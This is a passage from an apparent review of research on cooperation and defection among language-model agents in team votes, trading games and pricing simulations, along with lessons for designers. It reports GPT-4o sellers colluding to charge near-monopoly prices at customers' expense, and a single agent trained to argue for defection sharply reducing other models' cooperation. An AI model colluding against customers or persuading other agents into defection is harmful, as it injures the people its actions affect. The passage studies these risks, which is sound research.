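A control experiment suggests that cooperative training accounts for only part of the first increase. When Hsing and colleagues trained one member on general reasoning instead, its team cooperated 41 per cent of the time. But adding more of these members didn't help, and a team of five cooperated only 31 per cent of the time.

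Hsing and colleagues attribute the spread to persuasion. When trained agents could announce their votes but not give reasons, teams with one trained member cooperated 38 per cent of the time. Teams with four cooperated only 50 per cent of the time, even though four votes out of five should decide every round. Either the trained agents often voted to defect when they couldn't give reasons, or something else differed between the conditions, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of persuasion.

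Some cooperation remained after the researchers replaced the trained agents with ordinary ones. In teams that had included three trained agents, cooperation fell from 100 to 82.5 per cent. The remaining members could still see the outcome of the previous round, so they may have been responding to recent success rather than following a lasting norm.

Cooperation spread less easily when agents met in pairs. Hsing and colleagues mixed trained and neutral agents in a simulation of 100 agents trading food. Encounters between neutral agents led to a trade 35 per cent of the time when there were no trained agents, 30 per cent when trained agents made up two fifths of the population, and 38 per cent when they made up half. A single argument in a team discussion reaches everybody before the vote, but agents in the trading game may become distrustful before they meet enough cooperative partners.

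Defection can spread in the same way. One agent trained to argue for defection reduced cooperation among copies of another model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, from 62 to 13 per cent. A designer who relies on a few cooperative agents to influence the rest therefore also has to consider which other agents can join the discussion.

### Drawing design lessons

Simulations let designers discover with little effort how an agent might fail. Morri and colleagues' unconditional cooperator did very well against copies of itself, and its weakness appeared only when it played against a selfish learner. Training a model on small games can also change its behaviour outside them. Chen and colleagues report that training GPT-4o on a few hundred examples of Kantian reasoning in games raised its score for resisting harmful requests from 0.22 to 0.84, but didn't reduce its tendency to make things up.

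But a simulation can't be used to choose the goal, because its designer has already decided whose welfare counts. In a pricing experiment by Lu and colleagues, two competing sellers received prompts that implicitly encouraged collusion. Ordinary GPT-4o set higher prices than versions trained to be selfish or moral, and came close to what a monopolist would charge. The sellers were cooperating at their customers' expense, which would count as a success if welfare were measured only by the sellers' total profits.

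The definition of harm matters just as much. Tang and colleagues' agents learn to punish whatever reduces their own rewards. This works when defection hurts everyone, but in an orchard, an agent might fine a neighbour for picking an apple from a full patch just because it could have collected that apple itself. Tang and colleagues also set the fines to offset the gains from defecting, and their reported totals leave out both the fines and the cost of imposing them. Their results show that agents can learn to respond to well-chosen fines, but don't show whether the benefits of the fines exceed their costs.

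The same problem applies to choosing a prosocial weight. The best values in the grid games depended on the game and the training method, so reusing one for another task would be hard to justify. A designer can learn more by checking whether one design still beats another when the partners, the welfare measure or the estimate of harm changes. In Clean Up, for example, agents that maximised the group's total reward collected more than LASE agents but shared it less equally, so the better design depends on how much the designer values equality.
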